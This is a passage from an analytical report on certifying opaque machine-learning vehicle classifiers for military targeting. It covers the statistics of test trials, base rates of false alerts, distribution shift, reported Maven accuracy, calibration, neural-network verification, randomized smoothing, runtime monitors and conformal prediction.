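A single false alarm rate for "civilian vehicles" is an average over the vehicles and conditions the testers included. Suppose a certifier wants a separate rate for each of six look-alikes, such as tractors and fire engines, in four kinds of weather and from five viewing angles. That makes 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 combinations. Supporting an upper bound of 0.1% for each would take 360,000 independent trials. If the testers instead spread their original 3,000 trials evenly, each combination gets 25, which can only support an upper bound of 11% even if there are no false alarms.

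The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately, so a few of the 120 bounds could be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 120 hold, the testers must replace the 3 in 3/n with about 7.8, which brings the total to more than 900,000 trials.

Testers can run far fewer tests if they cover every pair of conditions instead of every triple. In this example, 30 well-chosen combinations cover each look-alike in each kind of weather, each look-alike at each angle, and each kind of weather at each angle. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) uses coverage of such combinations to describe where a classifier should work. Testing pairs is enough only if no serious error requires three conditions at once, such as a tractor in fog seen from directly above.

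Opacity makes it harder to defend the assumption that test results carry over to untested conditions. An engineer who understands a simple sensor can test it at 10 and 30 degrees and work out what it will do at 20. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, warns that testers can't infer how a black-box system will behave in untested scenarios. That is a little too strong, since a classifier that works at 10 and 30 degrees will often work at 20, but nobody can show from its weights that it will.

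Developers can also look for combinations of conditions that cause failures but that nobody thought to list. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes experiments that use a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, to find conditions under which a classifier fails systematically. The test data include 18 classes of military vehicle from public sources, and military and civilian vehicles filmed in France and Norway. A method like this could help testers decide where to concentrate their trials, though it can't find a failure in fog if the test set has no fog.

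### Where testing runs out

Aviation engineers faced the same statistical problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of about ten billion hours before its first failure. On average, observing that failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

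Butler and Finelli of NASA also checked whether fixing bugs during testing would reduce the testing time required. They extrapolated from a real program's test record and found that the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones, so later fixes improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

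Engineers have also tried having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Both papers conclude that this helps less than one would hope, because when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures probably share weaknesses as well.

A vehicle classifier running on video at ten frames per second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. With an error rate of one in a million per frame, and independent errors, it would still produce a false label about every 28 hours. A certificate should therefore give error rates per vehicle or per flight, so that commanders know how many mistakes to expect.

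Computers can now classify millions of test pictures quickly, which removes one of the obstacles that Butler and Finelli faced. But the pictures still have to be independent, and somebody has to know the right answers. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the answer key then became more important. If one label in 500 is wrong, testers will struggle to measure an error rate of one in 1,000.

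### Ten targets among a thousand vehicles

Users also can't tell from an error rate alone how often an alert is right. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are targets, and its classifier finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. On average, it will raise 9.5 true alerts (0.95 × 10) and 9.9 false ones (0.01 × 990), so about half the alerts are wrong. If the same 10 targets are among 10,000 vehicles, about 91% of the alerts are wrong.

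| | 1,000 vehicles | 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 | 10 |
| True alerts | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alerts | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 49% | 9% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, labeling 99% of all vehicles correctly. A program that never raised an alert would score 99% in the first column and 99.9% in the second, so overall accuracy is close to useless when targets are rare.

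A certifier can also work backwards from the required share of correct alerts to the false alarm rate. For nine in ten alerts to be right, the classifier can raise only about one false alert for its 9.5 true ones. With 1,000 vehicles, that requires a false alarm rate of about 0.11%, which testers can support with about 2,800 independent trials without a false alarm. With 10,000 vehicles, it requires a rate of about 0.011% and about 28,000 such trials. So the amount of testing needed depends on the amount of civilian traffic, and a certificate that is adequate for a desert road could be inadequate for a city.

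### From Southern to Northern California

All these calculations assume that the vehicles in the test resemble those the classifier encounters in use. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of it. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example when a camera starts producing blurred images. In a label shift, the mix of categories changes while each category looks the same, as when the 10 targets move from light traffic into heavy traffic. In a concept shift, the meaning of a label changes, as it would if a force decided that "military vehicle" should include pickups with mounted guns.

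Cody and colleagues measured the effect of a fairly mild shift. They trained a network to detect whether a picture contained an aircraft, using about 22,000 pictures from Southern California, then tested it on about 10,000 from Northern California. Their hypothetical operator wanted 98% accuracy, and the network reached 93%. The task and the two labels were the same, but some of the northern aircraft pictures had combinations of colour and brightness that never occurred with an aircraft in the southern ones.

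| Training pictures | Accuracy in Northern California |
|---|---|
| Southern only | 93% |
| Southern plus 157 northern, chosen at random | 95% |
| Southern plus 157 northern, chosen for their new combinations | 97% |
| Southern, then further training on 80% of the northern | 98% |

Adding 157 well-chosen pictures seems to have recovered most of the loss, which is encouraging for an armed force that can't collect thousands. However, the researchers removed those pictures from the test set, where they were probably among the hardest. If the original network had got all 157 wrong, removing them would have raised its score by about 1.5 points without any retraining. The better choice of pictures may therefore have helped less than it appears from the table.

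Other shifts reduce accuracy far more. The accuracy of the radar classifier that Shaya found relying on the background fell from 96.8% in its training scenes to 22.8% in new ones. The best published result on the new scenes, for the same kind of radar image, is only 33.6%. The collection, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), is a harder test than most older ones because it deliberately includes varied scenes, partly hidden vehicles and vehicles away from the centre of the image. According to *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), recent benchmarks suggest that even large models trained specially for overhead imagery cope well with some kinds of shift and badly with others.

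Testers can correct for some differences between test conditions and conditions of use if they know what the latter will be. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used the first day of road tests of self-driving cars to estimate a performance measure for the next two days. The estimates were off by 4.2% and 6.5%. Giving more weight to first-day situations that were more common on the later days cut the errors to 0.6% and 1.0%. A military tester could likewise give more weight to results from dusk or heavy traffic if those conditions will be more common in use, but weighting cannot correct for situations missing from the test.

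For this reason, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) recommend in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that an independent team compare the training and test data with a sample from the place of use. They add that a vehicle classifier may need updating as new vehicle models come onto the roads. This advice is sensible, but getting a representative sample from enemy-held territory can be very difficult.

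### Reported accuracy of military systems

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an often-quoted failure. An experimental program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile, seen at a slant by one sensor. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report on the trade site Defense One, Simpson says the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" and blames the training data. The report doesn't give the number of trials, so nobody can calculate a bound on the error rate from it.

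The best-known figures for Maven are also old. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so they can't be used in a calculation like the one above.

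Maven's recognition models have very likely improved since then. The agency that runs much of the work says they now match or beat people. CSIS also writes that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2023 and 2024, but it is describing the wider platform and gives no accuracy figure. It starts from an assessment of exercises in which about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That large gain in productivity is compatible with almost any false alarm rate.

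More recent evidence from the field is anecdotal. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, against targets that are not hidden.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi reports that during a 2019 raid near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three people inside died. A survivor said all three were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected this claim. Even if the survivor is right, an accuracy test would count the detection as a success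 because there was a vehicle on the road. Civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes, the rules of engagement and the quality of other intelligence, so the classifier's error rate can't be inferred from a rise in deaths.

### What a score of 0.9 means

The program's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy, because it was 90% confident but right a quarter of the time. Its scores were badly calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if about 90% of the objects it labels with a score of 0.9 really have that label, and likewise for every other score. Testers can check this by grouping results with similar scores and counting the correct labels in each group. If a classifier gives 200 vehicles a tank score of about 0.9, around 180 of them should be tanks.

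Training tends to push scores too high. The loss that training minimizes keeps falling as the score for the correct label approaches 1, so even after a large network labels every training picture correctly, training can reduce the loss further just by making the scores more extreme.

A common repair is to divide all the raw scores by the same number before applying the softmax. In the earlier example, dividing by 2 changes the final scores for tank, truck and car from 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19, and leaves their order the same. Developers choose the divisor that makes the scores fit the results on a separate set of labelled pictures. The repair takes little computation and often works well, as long as the pictures in use resemble the ones used to choose the divisor.

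A perfectly calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated when only the mix of vehicles changes. Suppose developers calibrate a tank detector on a set in which half the vehicles are tanks. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is a tank. Since the starting odds were even, the picture has multiplied them by nine. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank, the starting odds are 1 to 99. The same picture raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%, but the software still shows 0.9. Someone who knows the share of tanks on the road can correct the score, but in a war this share is often a guess.

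### Tests against an enemy who adapts

Random testing measures how often a classifier fails, but not how hard it is for an enemy to find the conditions that make it fail, however many trials are run. Suppose a classifier misses one tank in 1,000 in a large and representative test, always under the same unusual conditions. If those conditions arise by chance, the miss rate in use will also be about one in 1,000. If an enemy discovers them and can create them at will, the miss rate could rise towards 100%.

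Porter and colleagues advise testers to measure how quickly a skilled opponent can find a new weakness and how quickly the developers can counter it, rather than rely on a fixed list of known tricks. A team playing the enemy can supply these figures, but they depend on the team's skill and budget, so they don't measure the classifier alone.

A false alarm rate measured on civilian traffic should be more stable than a miss rate measured on enemy armour, because a farmer isn't trying to make a tractor look like a tank. But both rates depend on the alert threshold. If a force starts missing targets because the enemy has adapted, its commanders may lower the threshold, and the classifier will then flag more civilian vehicles than the certificate allows for.

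### What modest claims need

Much of the pessimism about testing comes from demanding extremely low error rates in every possible condition. A target classifier may not need error rates that low, or need to work in every condition. Littlewood and Strigini meant that the limit on what tests can show depends on the system and the evidence, and they complain that later writers credited them with a fixed numerical limit. Rob Ashmore, then at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reached a compatible conclusion in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), which argues that putting a number on software reliability is feasible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

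The most direct way to reduce the number of trials is to narrow the conditions of use. If the certificate covers one camera, two viewing angles, clear weather and three look-alikes, the 120 combinations shrink to six. Supporting a false alarm rate of 1% in each takes a total of 1,800 independent trials without a false alarm, which a well-funded programme could collect. Commanders must then leave the classifier off in conditions the certificate doesn't cover, such as fog.

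Testers can find where to draw these lines with stratified tests, which set a quota of trials for each important condition. Suppose the false alarm rate is 0.5% by day and 8% at dusk, and that 90% of the traffic passes by day and the rest at dusk. The average of 1.25% might look acceptable, but with separate figures the certifier can approve the classifier for daytime and refuse it for dusk. *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment*, by Anaudov, Chua and colleagues, proposes something similar for systems that detect hostile drones, with reference data that include hard-to-detect drones, a search for weak spots and clear go/no-go criteria.

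The required error rate may also be modest for drones. Shooting at a bird or a stray hobby drone over an empty field wastes ammunition but usually hurts nobody. A classifier that only sorts video for analysts can also have a fairly high false alarm rate if the analysts have the time and evidence to check its alerts. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a force also loses people when it lacks advanced technology. They added that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk if the people it replaces often fail. If analysts are wrong 16% of the time, as the old Maven comparison implies, nine mistakes in 100 independent trials are few enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a classifier's error rate is lower than theirs. The comparison is fair only if both are tested on the same pictures and their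 mistakes are equally harmful.

The remaining option is to collect evidence in service. Porter and colleagues compare this to the training of hospital doctors, who start with the safest tasks under supervision. An armed force could first use the classifier only to mark vehicles for analysts, while the software records what it would have done with more authority. Ten flights a day for ten months give 3,000 flights in real conditions, and if none contains a serious false alarm, the upper bound on the rate of such flights is about 0.1%. To count false alarms, somebody has to establish what the vehicles really were, which may be impossible for many of them.

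Each update also restarts the count of flights. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix software can introduce a new fault, which might do unlimited harm. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time without failure. A force that flies ten times a day and retrains its classifier every month gets only about 300 flights with each version, enough to support a claim that the error rate is at most 1% per flight.

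## What mathematical proofs and runtime monitors can establish

A mathematical proof can cover every image in a defined set, including images that nobody has taken, whereas tests cover only the images that testers try. A runtime monitor is a program that checks each image, or the classifier's answer to it, while the system is in use.

### Two meanings of "certified"

Machine-learning researchers often call a classifier "certified" when someone has proved that it has some property, even if the proof covers only one image and no authority has approved the result. *Machine Learning Certification*, an article from RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute, describes such a certificate as a statement with three parts: the property the model has, the threshold up to which it holds, and the range of inputs it covers. A buyer of a "certifiably robust" classifier gets a statement of this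 kind, which an authority can consider as evidence but which is not approval for use.

The property is usually local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at a given image if its label stays the same for every image within a stated distance. If x₀ is the given image and ε the largest permitted change to any colour value, the requirement is:

label(x) = label(x₀) for every image x in which no colour value differs from x₀ by more than ε

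Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value can change by up to two steps in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255, the number of possible pictures has more than 2,100 digits. A proof can cover all of these pictures at once, although nobody could test each one.

### Bound propagation with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network takes two pixels as input, with brightness 0.6 and 0.4. Neuron 1 doubles pixel 1 and subtracts pixel 2, and neuron 2 subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1. Each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network labels the image "tank" if neuron 1's output is larger, so the tank label's lead is neuron 1's output minus neuron 2's.

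Bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each step could produce, and feeds those ranges into the next step.

| | Original image | Each pixel may change by 0.1 | Each pixel may change by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Neuron 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
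| Lead of "tank" | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 1.4 |

With changes of up to 0.1, the lead can't fall below 0.1, which proves that the label is "tank" for every permitted image. With changes of up to 0.2, the lower limit is −0.4 and the proof fails, even though the label never changes. The −0.4 comes from combining neuron 1's lowest output with neuron 2's highest, which can't occur in the same image because the first needs pixel 1 at 0.4 and the second needs it at 0.8.

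Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If pixel 1 is darker than pixel 2, neuron 2 outputs zero, and the lead equals neuron 1's output, which is at least 0.2. Otherwise, the lead equals the value of pixel 1, which is at least 0.4. The label is safe in both cases. But each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons could produce about 10^15 cases.

The best verifiers therefore carry formulas as well as ranges through the layers, so that shared pixels can cancel out, and split cases only where necessary. Their bounds are still often loose, particularly when the limit applies to the total (Euclidean) distance between two images instead of to each colour value. The permitted images then form a ball, and a verifier that replaces it with a range for each of the n colour values is checking a box. The corners of that box are √n times as far from the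 centre as the ball's surface, or 55 times for a 32 by 32 colour picture. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep more of the ball's shape in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. On five networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, their method raised the share of pictures with a proof by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. They describe tight proofs of this kind for large networks as an open challenge.

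### What verifiers reached in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, 1,493 by proof and the rest by counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same verifier won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, 1,982 of them by proof. The tasks changed between the years, so the rise doesn't measure progress.

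The sizes of the networks hardly changed. The classifiers for 100 or 200 kinds of object have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, about as many as the smallest of the networks that Parrish and colleagues trained on armoured vehicles. The vision transformers, a newer design, have only about 70,000 weights and label about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. One network has 138 million weights, but its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 colour values, so its size means little unless the permitted change is also given. There is also an object detector, a cut-down version of the YOLO family that Air Sight's detector belongs to. It takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels and passes if it still finds the same object with at least one box.

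The competition report also gives results for classifiers trained to make proofs easier. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, including trucks, and TinyImageNet has 200 kinds.

| Pictures and network | Permitted change per colour value | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
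| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A change of 2/255 is invisible to most people. Ordinary training gets well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, so these classifiers are much less accurate in exchange for their guarantees. A commander might reasonably prefer a more accurate classifier without a proof. The verifier ran out of time on more of the wider network's pictures, so that network may be the more robust of the two at 2/255.

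Verifiers themselves have bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results, or missing counterexamples, from the fourth-placed tool, one from the winner, and none from the runner-up, which its makers wrote in two months using Anthropic's Claude. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one computer and failed on another because the machines rounded numbers differently. A certifier should therefore ask whether a proof covers the arithmetic of the drone's processor. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

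### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing suits large networks better because it uses only the network's outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each, classifies them and gives the label with the most votes. The guarantee applies to this voting system, not to the network alone.

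Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winning label then can't change for any image within a Euclidean distance R:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01:

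R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In this example, the leading label starts 2.33 standard deviations above an even split. A change of 0.25 reduces that lead by at most one standard deviation, so the label keeps at least 91% of the votes. A change of 0.58 could eliminate the lead and produce a tie.

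On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.58 is tiny. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can move by 0.58/√150,528, or about 0.0015, which is less than half of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 is a distance of 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The label may well stay the same after such a change, but nobody has proved that it will. If the whole change falls on a vehicle ten pixels square, each of the vehicle's values can move by about 0.034, or nearly nine steps, which is still slight.

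More computing doesn't increase the radius R much. If 300 noisy copies all get the label "tank", the 3/n rule supports pA = 0.99 with 95% confidence. The trials are independent here because the computer draws the noise afresh each time. If 30,000 copies all get that label, pA rises to 0.9999, but R rises only to 0.93. More noise gives a larger radius, but it also hides the vehicle. Noise of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale.

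### What the proofs leave out

Local robustness means that a classifier's label doesn't change within a given distance of an image, whether or not the label is correct. A program that labels every image "tank" is therefore locally robust everywhere, at any distance. The table of competition results avoids this problem by counting only pictures the classifier labels correctly, but somebody has to supply the correct labels, and the resulting percentage is again a test result for a sample of pictures.

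A proof about a picture in the test set also doesn't cover the next frame of drone video, which will almost certainly lie outside the permitted distance from that picture. Engineers can run the smoothing vote on each new frame, but nobody knows the right label in advance. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) argue in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that certification would need global robustness, which holds around every possible input. No useful classifier can literally have this property, because if it labels some images "tank" and others "truck", there must be a boundary where almost identical images get different labels.

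Most of what happens to a vehicle in a war changes its image by far more than the permitted distance. If a cloud moves away and every colour value rises by 0.1, the image changes by a distance of 39, nearly 70 times the radius in the smoothing example. Dust, battle damage, a camouflage net and an unusual viewing angle also make large changes, and a picture of a new type of vehicle isn't a small change to an old picture. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, note that most proof methods can model sensor noise but not changes in brightness, saturation and scale. Some methods handle such changes, but they alter the training or need a full model of how the image forms. One set of competition tasks covers camera movement, testing whether an indoor object keeps its label when the camera shifts by about a hundredth of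 a millimetre, which is less than a drone's camera shakes.

Gariel and colleagues, who work on civil aircraft, think nobody can systematically alter large parts of what a camera sees in open airspace. But an enemy on the ground can paint a tank or cover it with branches.

The more basic obstacle is that nobody can write down what the classifier is supposed to do. The competition includes small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write rules about what advice the network must give in particular situations, and a verifier can check those rules over whole ranges of situations. Individual pixels have no such meaning, and nobody has a formula that picks out all the pictures of tanks from all possible pictures. Anyone who had one could use it instead of the classifier. Gariel and colleagues likewise consider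 "performs well in any weather" difficult or impossible to specify formally. Proofs about images therefore use closeness to a known picture as a substitute for a specification, and according to RBC Borealis there is little guidance on how close a picture must be.

One way round this is to attach another network that generates the images. In another set of competition tasks, a generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier can then prove that the estimate is about right over a range of distances, which is a much more meaningful result. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and people still have to test whether real roads and vehicles look like them.

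Proofs of local robustness still have narrower uses. They can rule out mistakes caused by faint sensor noise for the images they cover, and a counterexample shows developers exactly which small change makes the classifier fail.

### Checking each image in use

A monitor only has to check whether the classifier's answer for the current image is reliable enough to use, not whether the classifier is right in general. If the answer fails this check, the system abstains, meaning it gives no label and either passes the image to a person or does nothing.

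If a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 vehicles and a monitor withholds 100 of the labels, including 40 of the wrong ones, the error rate falls from 5% of all labels to 1.1% of the remaining 900. Somebody then has to deal with the 100 vehicles left unlabelled, 60 of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Withholding a label is usually safe for a weapon looking for tanks, since it can break off the attack, but not for a gun that defends a ship from missiles. An enemy may also settle for making the system withhold labels continually.

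Many monitors check for unfamiliar inputs. A common method takes the numbers from one of the network's last layers and measures how far they lie from those of the training pictures. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the system abstains. This works well when unfamiliar objects produce numbers far from those of the training pictures. But the network learned its features in order to separate the labels on its list, so a combine harvester may produce much the same numbers as a tank.

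Other monitors compare different sensors. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each wrongly flag 1% of civilian vehicles. If their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same vehicle only 0.01% of the time. But both may misclassify large metal tractors. If the radar wrongly flags 30% of the civilian vehicles that the camera wrongly flags, the joint rate is 0.3%, thirty times higher. Testers should therefore measure the pair's false alarm rate directly instead of multiplying the two separate rates. Requiring agreement also means missing more targets. If each system finds 90% of the tanks and their misses are independent, both find only 81%.

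### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Developers take pictures that played no part in training, say 99 of them, and record how far each correct label's score fell short of 1. They then take the 95th smallest shortfall. If it is 0.80, the software lists every label that scores at least 0.20 for a new vehicle. The vehicle in the earlier example, with scores of 0.66 for tank, 0.24 for truck and 0.10 for car, gets the answer "tank or truck". A system could be set to abstain whenever the list has more than one label.

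The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works. If the new vehicle is the same sort of case as the other 99, its shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the right label is on the list.

"The same sort of case" means exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the 99 pictures come from last summer's flights and the new one shows a snowy road, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. An enemy can also break the assumption deliberately by changing tactics.

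Even when the 95% figure holds, it is an average over all vehicles. If a tenth of the traffic is tractors, and the list misses the right label for half of the tractors but no other vehicles, the overall rate is still 95%. Developers can calibrate each type of vehicle separately if they have enough pictures of each. No list can contain the right label if it isn't among the classifier's categories.

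### An aerospace monitor and its results

*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor meant to certify individual outputs of a classifier used in aircraft. The monitor makes 1,000 slightly altered copies of an image and counts how many get the same label as the original. If the count is high enough, it accepts the label. Otherwise it flags the image for a human expert. The idea is that small random changes usually leave a correct label unchanged, but tend to change the wrong label given to an image that an attacker has carefully altered.

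The tests used two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 84% and 88%. Each label had its own setting for the size of the random changes and its own required count. The altered images came from a standard attack that could change each value by at most 0.5% of its range. The results below are for the more accurate network, next to those of LID, an older method that uses the network's internal values.

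| Label | Genuine images accepted, DEM | Genuine images accepted, LID | Altered images caught, DEM | Altered images caught, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 76% | 99% | 54% |
| Truck | 86% | 83% | 95% | 45% |
| Automobile | 65% | 80% | 94% | 43% |
| Cat | 51% | 74% | 91% | 52% |

DEM catches far more attacks, but it could give experts a heavy workload. At its false-alarm rate for automobiles, an expert would have to review 350 of every 1,000 genuine, correctly labeled images. If attacks are rare, nearly all the images the expert reviews will be false alarms.

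Katz and colleagues say that the results as a whole don't meet aerospace standards, but that some labels do well enough for regulators. The second claim looks too generous. They cite a limit of one in a billion per operating hour for the worst failures. For frogs, the best label, they had 452 altered images, and even a perfect score on those would show only that the monitor misses no more than about 0.7% of such images.

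More seriously for targeting, the test excluded every image that the networks had already mislabelled, so the monitor's performance on ordinary mistakes is unknown. There is reason to expect it to be worse, because a classifier that confidently labels a tractor as a tank will probably do so for all 1,000 copies of the image. The classifier may be relying on the grass around the vehicle, for example, which is the same in every copy.

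### A simple monitor around an opaque classifier

A certificate could be based on the monitor instead of the classifier. In the aircraft landing system that Durand and colleagues describe, a learned model finds the runway but doesn't operate the controls. Other software, certified in the conventional way, limits and monitors the model's output. Nobody has to explain the model's weights as long as that software can stop a bad output from doing harm.

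Engineers could do something similar for a vehicle classifier with a few rules in ordinary code. A reviewer can trace each rule to a requirement and test it.

| Rule | What it ensures | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Raise alerts only inside an approved area | No alerts elsewhere, if the navigation is accurate | A civilian truck inside the area |
| Ignore objects whose measured length doesn't fit the target | No alerts for cars or houses | A combine harvester as long as a tank |
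| Abstain outside the tested altitudes and camera angles | The classifier keeps to part of its conditions of use | Reliance on the background within those conditions |
| Abstain if the picture is too dark or blurred | No labels from very poor pictures | An unfamiliar vehicle in good light |

These guarantees hold whatever the classifier has learned, as long as the sensors feeding the rules work. An authority could truthfully certify that the system raises no alerts outside a given area. That is very valuable for a weapon, and Directive 3000.09 already calls for weapons to keep to the time and area the commander intended. If the area contains only enemy armour, such rules might be nearly enough.

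These checks do not establish whether a vehicle is military or civilian, which is the question that matters most in mixed traffic. The surrounding software may be able to check a detected runway independently against a map, but no such map exists for military trucks. A monitor that checks the label will therefore usually be learned too, or at least tuned on data. DEM's procedure is short enough for any programmer to read, but its limits come from a calibration set and its evidence comes from the network it is checking.

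A learned monitor needs the same evidence as a classifier, but it can still be useful if its task is easier, such as recognising fog. To measure how many of the classifier's mistakes the monitor catches, testers need a sample of those mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one in ten, they need about 30 independent mistakes, all of them caught. If the classifier mislabels one vehicle in 100, they would have to show it about 3,000 vehicles to collect that many.

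## Whether opacity should rule out certification

An authority could have good test results, a few proofs and a working monitor for a classifier even though nobody can explain how it recognises a tank. Some people would refuse a certificate for that reason alone, at least for a classifier in a weapon. Others think good results should be enough.

### The case for certifying by performance

The argument from performance has three premises. The first is that what matters in target identification is attacking the right objects. The second is that testers can show, without knowing how a classifier works, that it reliably picks the right objects. The third is that in some conditions a classifier makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise do the job. If all three are true, an authority may certify the classifier for those conditions, however opaque it is.

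Medicine provides a precedent for using something before understanding how it works. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they gave it to patients for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it does so in 1971.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, develops the argument well in her essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control". Cummings objects that nobody agrees what this means, and that it often leaves people with tasks they do badly, such as judging a target in seconds while flying a jet under fire. She prefers "meaningful human certification", which applies to two layers of target identification.

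In the first layer, people decide that a particular building, vehicle or person is a legitimate target, and under what conditions it remains one. The second layer, in the weapon's design, concerns whether the weapon can identify and engage that target more reliably than a person could. Before a force may use an autonomous weapon against moving or unexpected targets, Cummings wants proof that the weapon is significantly better than people in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to sudden changes and following the rules of engagement. If a weapon ever met that standard, Cummings thinks there would be an obligation to use it.

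In 2019 Cummings judged that learned vision was far below this standard and would remain so for the near future. The essay shows a network that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions but mislabelled them at odd angles. Vehicles in unusual positions are much more common on battlefields than on roads. Engineers also had no way to predict which images would cause a mistake. Image classifiers have improved a lot since then, so this judgement needs new tests. But networks can still fail in unfamiliar conditions, as Shaya's radar networks did when their performance collapsed in new scenes.

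Cummings names one weapon that already passes, the Tomahawk cruise missile. It compares the ground with a stored digital map and hits fixed, well-mapped targets more accurately than a pilot could. But its scene matching uses no machine learning, so it is a precedent for certifying a weapon by its results, not for certifying an opaque one.

### The embassy and the Black Hawks

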